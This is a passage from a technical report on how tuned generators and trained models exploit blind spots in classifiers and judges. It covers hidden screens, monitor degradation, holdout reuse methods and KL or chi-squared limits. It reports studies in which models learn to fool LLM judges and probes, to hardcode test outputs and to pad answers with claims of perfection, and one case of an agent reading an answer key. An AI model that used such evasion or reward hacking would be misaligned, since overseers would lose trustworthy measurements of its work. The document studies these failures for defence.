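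| Filters both | 0.7% | 25.3% | 0.63 | 12.9% → 7.7% |

In the first two rows, the generator retrains on everything the first classifier accepts. Every kind of blind-spot world grows at the same rate, so the hidden screen keeps catching four-fifths of them. In the last row, retraining removes the kinds the hidden screen catches, while the ratio of the kinds it misses to sound worlds grows by a factor of 0.99 / 0.81 = 1.22 per round. After 20 rounds, a quarter of the accepted worlds are faulty, but the hidden screen's rejection rate has fallen, which a developer would take for an improvement.

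Filtering only the agent's worlds works best in this example. It discards a tenth of the sound worlds, and the rejection rate still serves as an audit. But it doesn't stop the drift, and after 50 rounds 42% of the agent's worlds would be faulty. The hidden screen is also no longer separate from the generator's reward if that reward depends on the agent's progress, as it does in *Socratic-SWE*, because the screen affects which worlds the agent trains on.

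Using the hidden screen to choose a checkpoint does not change the generator's weights, so a single choice reveals little about the screen. But if training continues from the chosen checkpoint, all later worlds come from a generator that the screen helped select, and the effects of repeated choices add up.

Engineers can also pass a hidden screen's verdicts on to the generator. If the rejection rate rises, an engineer may change a prompt or the training data and keep whatever lowers the rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this kind of overfitting in a project on self-improving agents. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories of code reached 80% exact agreement with human labels, but only 51.9% agreement on the full suite of 54 repositories. One of the project's agents also cheated by reading the answer key, so a developer has to store a hidden screen's labels where no agent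 can open them.

### Evasion transfers to judges outside the training loop

Hiding a screen does little good if worlds that fool the visible screen also fool the hidden one. Wong and colleagues tested this in their coding environment, using responses from three training runs in which the model had learned to evade a judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in training also lost accuracy on the same responses, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. With so few runs the estimates are rough, and the interval for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up better.

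Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the transfer against known answers. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Zhou also checked each final answer against a known solution, but never used the result in a prompt or reward. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

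Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. The table shows how often each model accepted wrong and correct answers before and after training. The figures for correct answers are calculated from the differences Zhou reports.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
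| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

After the model was trained, every judge accepted more wrong answers, including judges from other companies and a judge more than three times the model's size. The set-up was unfavourable, since four in five answers were wrong and a model can only make its wrong answers more convincing. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

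When Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. A hidden screen for generated video could do something similar by predicting the outcome from the starting frame and the robot's actions before it processes the rest of the video. Convincing footage would then be less likely to fool it, but it would need to predict physical outcomes well.

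### Monitors of different types

The hidden judges in these two experiments were all language models reading the same text as the judge used in training. Experiments at Aether Research in 2026 also included activation probes. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, wrote short programs and earned a reward for passing a public test, so it could cheat by hardcoding the expected output. In each run the researchers subtracted one monitor's suspicion score from the reward, then checked how the monitors they had left out performed. The monitors were a weak language model (Haiku 3), a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat) and two probes. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so only a change in the text could mislead them.

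Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse at telling cheating from honest code, and training against the weak language model made the probes worse at it too. After training against the strong language model, most of the other monitors were slightly better than in runs without any monitor. The model in training rarely fooled the strong monitor.

These results come from one model in one environment, with few runs per condition and wide error bars, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The researchers write that they could not have predicted whether probes and language models would degrade each other. A developer shouldn't assume that a hidden screen is safe just because it works differently from the visible one.

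### A shifted score can be repaired, lost discrimination cannot

A hidden screen can fail in two ways that look alike from its rejection rate. Its scores for faulty worlds may drift below the threshold while staying well above its scores for sound worlds. Or the two groups' scores may come to overlap, so that the screen can no longer tell them apart. The Aether researchers measured the separation with the *sensitivity index*:

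d′ = (average score of faulty worlds − average score of sound worlds) / standard deviation

Suppose a screen scores worlds for suspicion from 0 to 1 and rejects any that score above 0.5. Sound worlds average 0.1 and faulty ones 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. If training lowers the faulty worlds' average to 0.4, the screen misses 84% of them, but d′ (the gap between the two averages in standard deviations) is still 3. With the threshold lowered to 0.25, the screen catches 93% of the faulty worlds and rejects only 7% of the sound ones. If the sound worlds' average also rises to 0.4, d′ is zero and no threshold can separate the two groups.

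One of the Aether runs shows how monitors can lose the ability to tell cheating answers from honest ones. The model trained against the weak monitor learned to declare hundreds of times that its code was perfect, in both honest and dishonest answers. The weak monitor's suspicion scores for cheating answers fell to zero. The strong monitor still scored cheating answers as suspicious, but it began to score honest ones that way too. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its chance of ranking a random cheating answer above a random honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%. The probes lost all discrimination because they scored every answer as suspicious.

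Zhou's judges also became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Most accepted correct answers about as often as before, and Llama accepted fewer. If their scores had only shifted upward, they would have accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

In the Aether runs, hidden monitors' scores shifted more often than the monitors lost their ability to discriminate, though the researchers were unsure how seriously to take this. If the pattern holds, a developer could fix many hidden screens by resetting their thresholds. This requires labelled worlds from the current generator, because worlds from the original one would still receive the old scores. Someone therefore has to inspect a few hundred new worlds from time to time, even when a classifier does the routine auditing.

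### Overfitting to the audit sample

A hidden screen that never makes a mistake can still mislead a developer who consults it often, because each reading comes from a limited sample. Suppose that 64 checkpoints of a generator all produce 4% faulty worlds. The developer audits 1,000 worlds from each and keeps the checkpoint with the fewest failures. The standard error of each measured failure rate is

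√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points

The lowest of the 64 rates understates the true rate, on average, by at most about

0.62 × √(2 ln 64) = 0.62 × 2.88 = 1.8 percentage points

Afrin and Shihab derive the same kind of bound for selection among candidates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average understatement is about 1.45 percentage points, so the winner would appear to fail about 2.5% of the time instead of 4%. Auditing another 1,000 worlds from the winner would give an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

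The problem gets worse when earlier answers influence later questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, labelled them at random and reserved half as a holdout. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier can do better than 50% on random labels, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes.

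### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, puts itself between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for every example. For a generator, an example could be a prompt with a fixed random seed, and the quantity could be 1 if the current checkpoint turns that prompt into a faulty world and 0 if it doesn't. Thresholdout then works as follows:

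1. The developer randomly divides the prompts into a training set, which is open to inspection, and a holdout, which only Thresholdout can use.
2. For each question, Thresholdout computes the average on both sets.
3. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the average from the *training set*. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
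5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is empty, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and the noise is negligible. If 3% of the training prompts and 5% of the holdout prompts lead to faulty worlds, Thresholdout returns 3% and the budget stays the same. If the rates for a later checkpoint are 2% and 9%, Thresholdout returns about 9% and the budget shrinks by one. The developer can therefore ask many questions about a generator if its rates are similar on both sets, but only a few if it has overfitted to the training prompts.

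The noise prevents a developer from working out the holdout average by asking many nearly identical questions and seeing where the answer switches. The idea of adding it comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can affect the answers. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave estimates close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

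In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of questions that use up budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the guarantee requires a very large holdout. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, and answers that must all be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. Using a fresh sample for every question would take about 166,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiments and wrote that the values in the proof were not meant for direct use.

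Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the problem was general. Even after they tightened the bounds for methods of this type, reusing a holdout beat fresh samples only when both the dataset and the number of questions were large. The bounds have to hold even for an analyst who deliberately tries to overfit, which most developers don't do. Their method, Guess and Check, lets the analyst propose an estimate with a margin of error and uses the holdout to test it. Each wrong guess makes it harder to confirm narrow margins later, while correct guesses have little effect. The analyst doesn't have to fix a budget in advance.

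### The Ladder

A developer who only wants to know the best checkpoint so far can use a simpler method. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed one for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and a leaderboard shows their best scores. Let R be the lowest failure rate published so far, r the newly measured rate and η a fixed margin:

If r < R − η, publish r, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, publish R again.

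A checkpoint therefore produces the same answer whether it is slightly better, equal or much worse. If the published rate starts at 4% and the margin is half a percentage point, the rate can improve at most eight times, however many checkpoints the developer tests. With so few informative answers, the developer cannot learn much about the quirks of the sample.

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard and prove that, after *k* submissions scored on *n* examples, its error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can be of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. They demonstrate this larger error with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random predictions, keeps those that score above average and combines them by majority vote. The combined submission scores well on the leaderboard's examples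 but no better than chance on any others.

Since the right margin is hard to guess, Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the data. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where *s* is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between the new submission and the previous best, and *n* is the number of examples. Under the attack, with 4,000 examples, this version's scores were only slightly biased, while the ordinary leaderboard's were badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it gave nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the method does no harm.

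The Ladder doesn't remove the 1.8-point error in the example with 64 checkpoints, which comes from a formula of the form √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error below that order, even if the developer fixes all the submissions in advance. Sharing a hidden screen increases the number of examples needed. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder's guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to the number of accounts, so ten teams with separate accounts would need about ten times as many.

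### Fresh samples do not correct the classifier

These methods all protect against overfitting to a particular sample. If the hidden screen is a classifier, it is easier for the developer to generate new worlds for every check. Holdout reuse matters more when people have to label the worlds or test them on a real robot, because each new example then takes time.

Testing on more fresh worlds does not correct a systematic error in the hidden classifier. Suppose that 5% of checkpoint A's worlds are faulty, all of kinds that the hidden screen always rejects, and 15% of checkpoint B's are faulty, all of kinds that it always accepts. If the screen also rejects 10% of sound worlds, it rejects 14.5% of A's output and 8.5% of B's. A developer who chooses the checkpoint with the lower rejection rate picks B, and a larger audit makes that wrong choice more certain. Thresholdout and the Ladder would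 both measure the rejection rates correctly, but the developer needs to compare the rates of faulty worlds.

### How often to check

Frequent checks catch drift early. In the running example, where the hidden screen is used only for audits, its rejection rate rises from 12.9% at the start to 14.7% after ten rounds of retraining, 20.9% after 20 and 63% after 50. A developer who audited only after round 50 would find the problem when three in four accepted worlds were already faulty. The Aether researchers also saw monitors degrade gradually, and they suggest checking a few times during a run.

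The sample size matters as much as the schedule. With 1,000 worlds per audit, the increase after ten rounds is about the size of the sampling error, and the developer would probably notice nothing until round 20. With 10,000 worlds, it is nearly four times the sampling error and hard to miss. If worlds and classifier runs take little compute, a few large audits are better than many small ones, because they give the developer fewer chances to react to noise.

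How much the checks leak depends on how many different sequences of answers the developer could receive. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of alarms. Suppose a developer runs 100 checks on the same examples and then wants to estimate the final failure rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. If every check can return either answer, there are 2^100 possible sequences, and a standard bound requires about 91,000 examples. If the developer stops after two alarms, there are 5,051 possible sequences, and about 15,300 examples are enough. A single measurement with no earlier checks would need about 4,600.

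The risk of ending up with a bad generator also depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Suppose that of every 100 training runs, 70 produce a good generator, 24 produce a bad one that the hidden screen catches, and 6 produce a bad one that it misses. A developer who discards each run that the screen catches and restarts with a new random seed ends up with a bad generator 6 times in 76, or about 8% of the time. This figure stays the same after any number of restarts, because each run is independent. It can rise if the developer uses the alarms to decide how to change the training method, since some changes turn bad runs that the screen catches into bad runs that it misses.

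*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* makes the same distinction for tests of whether an AI system has the intended goals. The essay compares it to looking for a French speaker in the street. A woman looks for someone who can translate a phrase, and the first person to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster that states the phrase and offers a million pounds for a translation. People who see the poster can look the answer up, so a correct translation no longer identifies a French speaker. The essay acknowledges that selection achieves little with a weak test. If only 1% of candidates are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a candidate that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good.

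A developer can limit leakage by deciding in advance what each alarm will trigger, such as a return to the last checkpoint that passed. The developer can also keep one test for the end. The competition platform Kaggle does this by splitting its test examples into two parts, one for the public leaderboard and one for the final ranking. For generated worlds, people could inspect a random sample that played no part in earlier decisions as the final test.

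### What it costs to reserve a good classifier

Auditing a few thousand worlds takes little compute, and a screen used only for auditing discards no sound worlds. The main drawback is that the developer gives up the protection the hidden screen would provide in training or as a filter, such as the drop from 3.8% to 0.7% faulty worlds in the running example.

The cost can be much larger when one of the two classifiers is clearly better. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve grade-school mathematics problems, using judges of different sizes as the only reward. The results for a model with half a billion parameters show what the developer has to weigh up:

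| Judge used in training | Wrong answers the judge accepts, start → late in training | Correct answers on held-out problems, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

If the developer reserves the larger judge for audits and trains against the smaller one, the audits will probably reveal the collapse, but the model is still ruined. Training against the larger judge preserves the model's accuracy but leaves the smaller one as auditor, and the smaller judge accepted 45% of wrong answers before any training began. Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and model, and size did not reliably predict how exploitable a judge was across model families. On a scale where 1 means that the judge came to accept every wrong answer, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ranged from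 0.37 to 0.85.

The Aether results also support training against the stronger classifier, since that left most of the hidden monitors intact. But *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a forum reply to the essay on misalignment detectors, points out that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well the developer can measure the outcome and how much retraining will cost. It may be worth reserving the strongest classifier when a failure would be serious and the developer has another adequate one to train with.

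Before deciding, a developer could run two short trials, training the generator against each classifier in turn and using labelled worlds to measure how much the other degrades. If a generator that learns to evade the weaker classifier also evades the stronger one, holding the stronger one back gains little, and the developer might as well use it in training and have people do the audits. Otherwise, the stronger classifier can both filter the agent's worlds and provide the audit figures, as long as its verdicts stay out of the generator's training data.

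## KL penalties and divergence limits on the generator

A developer can limit how far tuning moves the generator, instead of improving the classifier or hiding its verdicts. This keeps the generator near its original output, where worlds in the classifier's blind spots are rare. Most of the evidence comes from language models tuned on reward models and some from simulated control tasks, but none from generators of worlds.

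### The penalty and the limit

Let r(x) be the reward for world *x*, such as 1 if it passes the screen and 0 if it doesn't, with π₀ and π again for the original and tuned generators' probabilities. With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

E_π[ r(x) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E_π is the average over the tuned generator's worlds. With a hard limit *K*, training maximises E_π[r(x)] alone, subject to D_KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ *K*.

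Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, start from the exact solution of the penalised problem:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp[ r(x)/β ] / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The hard limit has a solution of the same form, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives. In that solution, β takes whatever value brings the divergence up to the limit. Each penalty weight β therefore corresponds to a divergence, but that divergence depends on the rewards. When it is small, it is about Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the original generator, so halving β roughly quadruples the divergence.

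In the running example, suppose the generator can change the proportions of its three kinds of world but can't select individual worlds within a kind. The reward for each kind is then the screen's acceptance rate, which is 0.90 for sound worlds, 0.05 for obviously faulty worlds and 0.99 for worlds in the blind spot.

| Penalty weight β | KL from original (nats) | Obvious faults generated | Blind-spot worlds generated | Faulty share of accepted worlds | Yield |
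|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 8.6% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0% | 13% | 14% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 2.2 | 0% | 69% | 71% | 0.28 |

Lowering the weight from 0.2 to 0.05 adds only 0.13 nats of divergence, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.02 adds almost 2. A developer who picks a weight without measuring the resulting divergence could easily ruin the generator. Many developers therefore adjust the weight during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes.

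A KL penalty weight that works for one generator may not work for another. Rafailov and colleagues tried seven weights on language models of three sizes, using three methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At the same weights, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones, and models trained with one of the methods generally moved less than those trained with the other two.

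### Measuring the distance for a world generator

The natural reference is a frozen copy of the generator from before anyone tuned or selected it to pass. For language models, developers usually use the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. A reference that is updated along with the generator offers much less protection. In the running example, each round of retraining after the second moves the generator by at most about 0.001 nats, but after fifty rounds it is 2.4 nats from the original. PPO's built-in penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model, so it limits how fast the model changes more than how much it changes in total.

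A token-based generator writes a world as a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and assigns a probability to each one. To estimate the divergence, the developer samples worlds from the tuned generator, runs both the tuned and original generators on them, adds up ln(π/π₀) over the tokens of each world, and averages the totals. A small average per token can therefore add up to a large divergence. At 0.001 nats per token, the divergence over a world of 10,000 tokens is 10 nats. Turning the running example's generator into one that makes only blind-spot worlds takes 3.9 nats, or about 0.0004 per token at that length.

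A diffusion model, the usual kind of video generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In the version with fresh noise at every step, each step draws from a normal distribution. The network predicts the mean, and the developer fixes the variance σ_t². The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. The total over all steps is

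D = Σ_t E[ ‖μ_t − μ₀_t‖² / (2σ_t²) ]

where μ_t and μ₀_t are the means that the tuned and original networks predict from the same partly denoised video. This total covers the whole denoising path, including differences that leave no trace in the finished video, so it is an upper bound on the divergence between finished videos. The formula does not work for samplers that add no noise after the start, because the variances are then zero.

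*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) estimates the KL divergence without needing either model's probabilities. It trains a discriminator, a classifier that tells the tuned policy's behaviour from the original's. An ideal discriminator's log-odds equal ln(π/π₀), so for a generator, averaging them over the tuned model's worlds gives the KL divergence. A real discriminator that overlooks a subtle fault, such as an object that never slips in a robot's grasp, would underestimate the divergence in the worlds where accuracy matters most.

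### How far a limit protects against a blind spot

To find the smallest divergence that a given amount of exploitation requires, sort all worlds into two groups, those in the blind spot and the rest. Suppose the blind spot's share of generated worlds rises from *q* to *s*. Sorting worlds into groups can never increase the KL divergence, and it leaves the divergence unchanged if the proportions within each group stay the same. The least possible divergence is therefore that of a distribution with only two outcomes:

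D_min = s · ln(s/q) + (1 − s) · ln[ (1 − s)/(1 − q) ]

For a rise from 2% to 50%, this gives 0.5 × ln 25 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.98) = 1.61 − 0.34 = 1.27 nats. If the share starts at 0.01%, it gives 0.5 × ln 5,000 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9999) = 4.26 − 0.35 = 3.9 nats. The same formula gives the highest share a blind spot can reach under a given limit:

| KL limit (nats) | Highest share, starting from 2% | Highest share, starting from 0.01% |
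|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 43% | 16% |
| 2 | 67% | 28% |
| 3.9 | almost 100% | 50% |

A limit protects much better against rare faults than against fairly common ones. A blind spot that starts at 2% of the generator's output needs a very tight limit, and how tight the developer can make it depends on how much useful change it would also prevent. Removing every obvious fault from the running example's generator takes about 0.2 nats. But a generator that used the same 0.2 nats to favor the blind spot could raise the blind spot's share from 2% to 16%, because the limit restricts the amount of change but not its direction.

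### Why a penalty works much like stopping early

The best-known measurements of quality against KL divergence are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold score and labelled pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and *b* and *c* for fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

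Best-of-*n*: R = d · (b − c · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (b − c · ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. Under the first, the gold score peaks at d = b/(2c) and returns to its starting level at d = b/c, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, the gold score loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to about 10 nats.

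Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores, but two sizes of language model peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests the safe distance depends more on the classifier than on the generator. It also depends on the optimization method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* selection to produce the same improvement or damage.

Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of different weights to reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. It only made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping the run early would. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

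The running example shows why a penalty and early stopping can lead to the same place. Each round of retraining multiplies a world's probability by its acceptance rate a(x) and rescales. After *k* rounds:

π_k(x) = π₀(x) · a(x)^k / Z = π₀(x) · exp[ k · ln a(x) ] / Z

After *k* rounds, the generator is exactly the solution of the KL-penalised problem with reward ln a(x) and weight β = 1/*k*. Stopping after 20 rounds therefore gives the same generator as training to convergence with a penalty weight of 0.05. The penalty determines where the generator stops along its training path, but doesn't steer that path away from the classifier's blind spot.

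Real training doesn't follow this path exactly, so penalties may sometimes help more than they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But to get a better result at the same distance, the developer usually has to improve the reward. Coste and colleagues did this with conservative ensembles, so a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Gao and colleagues' second curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. With weak penalties, the models peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so a developer who evaluated them only at the end would have missed the best checkpoint.

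### A limit that grows with the logarithm of the training data

A classifier trained on more examples should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more in a simplified model of language-model training. They prove that

Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The symbols mean the following:

- **Δ** is the average gain in gold score over the original model.
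- **σ** is the standard deviation of the gold score among possible answers.
- **K** is the KL limit in nats.
- **M** is the number of labelled comparisons behind the proxy, each of which marks the better of two answers.
- **p** is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two arguments. First, if gold scores follow a normal distribution, a standard inequality shows that a model within *K* nats of the original gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive *t*. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Second, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the rest. The best of *N* independent normal scores exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N), which leads to the logarithm in the bound.

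Loosening the limit *K* beyond ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the bound any further. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a limit that grows roughly like ln(pM). If *p* is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a limit of 5.3 nats, and a million support only 9.9. For a screen trained on individually labelled worlds, the same argument gives ln(1 + pM), which is lower by at most 0.7 nats.

They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labelled pairs to train proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold score reached at any level of optimisation. With error-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With noisy labels, about a third of which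 differed from the error-free ones, it explained about 95% to 96%.

The test gives good evidence that the benefit of more data grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted almost as well as the square root with clean labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. With the larger proxies and clean labels, the square root predicted significantly better. These fits describe the height of the peak, but a developer setting a limit needs to know the distance at which the peak occurs.

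The formula would be a risky guide for a screen with a blind spot. A limit of 5.3 nats would let the running example's generator make nothing but blind-spot worlds, which takes only 3.9 nats. In Aouad and colleagues' model, every answer's quality is independent and label noise averages out with enough comparisons. Systematic labelling mistakes would remain, so more labels with the same mistakes would not justify a looser limit.

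### Rare outputs with extreme scores

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail however tight it is. This can happen when the original model's proxy scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a score above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Another model can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes at such a small divergence, so almost all of the apparent gain is error.

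The proof raises the probability of a score above *t* to *c/t*, which contributes at least *c* to the average, and then lets *t* grow. Suppose the original probability of a score above *t* is 1/t³, and *c* is 10. For *t* = 1,000, the new model produces such a score 1% of the time, and the two-outcome formula gives a divergence of about 0.15 nats. For *t* = 1,000,000, it produces such a score once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the original probability is e^(−t), each change would require about 10 nats.

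Current reward models may have heavy-tailed scores, but this has not been established. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A language model that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They could not search every sequence, so more extreme scores may exist.

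Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the screen's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this was because the errors depended on quality. Blind spots are a clear case of such dependence, since the screen's error there is large only because the worlds are faulty.

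Heavy tails matter less for an ordinary screen, because a pass/fail verdict or a probability between 0 and 1 has no extreme values. Kwa and colleagues point out that runaway reward can't occur when the reward is bounded. The heavy-tail objection applies when the generator's reward is unbounded, such as a raw classifier score or the agent's return in the generated world. A developer could cap such a reward, but this would also remove the extra credit for exceptionally useful worlds. Even with bounded verdicts, the generator can still exploit the classifier's blind spots. Worlds in a blind spot that make up 2% of the generator's original output can grow to 43% within a KL divergence of 1 nat.

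### Chi-squared divergence as an alternative

Some researchers propose replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[ π(x)/π₀(x) ] − 1

A world that has become 1,000 times more likely contributes 6.9 to the average that defines KL divergence, but 999 to the average that defines chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The average of any score can rise by at most √χ² times the score's standard deviation under the original generator, so a cap on chi-squared divergence limits the rise in average reward even when the reward is heavy-tailed, as long as its variance is finite.

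The difference also matters for ordinary blind spots. Suppose the developer sets each limit just high enough for the generator to remove all its obvious faults, which is 0.20 for KL and 0.22 for chi-squared. A generator that used the whole allowance on a blind spot could reach these shares:

| Blind spot's starting share | Highest share under the KL limit | Highest share under the chi-squared limit |
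|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Zhang and colleagues show that the best generator under a chi-squared limit multiplies each world's original probability by its reward minus a threshold, r(x) − *t*, and drops worlds with rewards below *t*. With *t* = 0.05, the running example's generator no longer produces obvious faults, and the ratio of blind-spot to sound worlds rises by 11%. A KL penalty with β = 0.2 leaves a few obvious faults and raises that ratio by 57%, because it multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward.

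Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from chi-squared divergence. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the original policy, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

In the running example, ρ is 0.92. For the generator tuned with β = 0.05, which has a chi-squared divergence of 0.81, the bound guarantees that the share of sound worlds among those generated has risen by at least 6.6 percentage points. The actual rise is 6.9 points, from 80% to 86.9%. With β = 0.02, the bound allows a large loss, and the share has fallen to 31%. To use this check, the developer needs labelled worlds only from the original generator, plus an estimate of the divergence. But the guarantee applies to the share of sound worlds among all generated worlds, not among the accepted ones alone. At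 β = 0.05, the faulty share of accepted worlds has risen from 3.8% to 14%, even though generated worlds have improved overall.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy alone did serious damage. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using each method's best penalty weight.

| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
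|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

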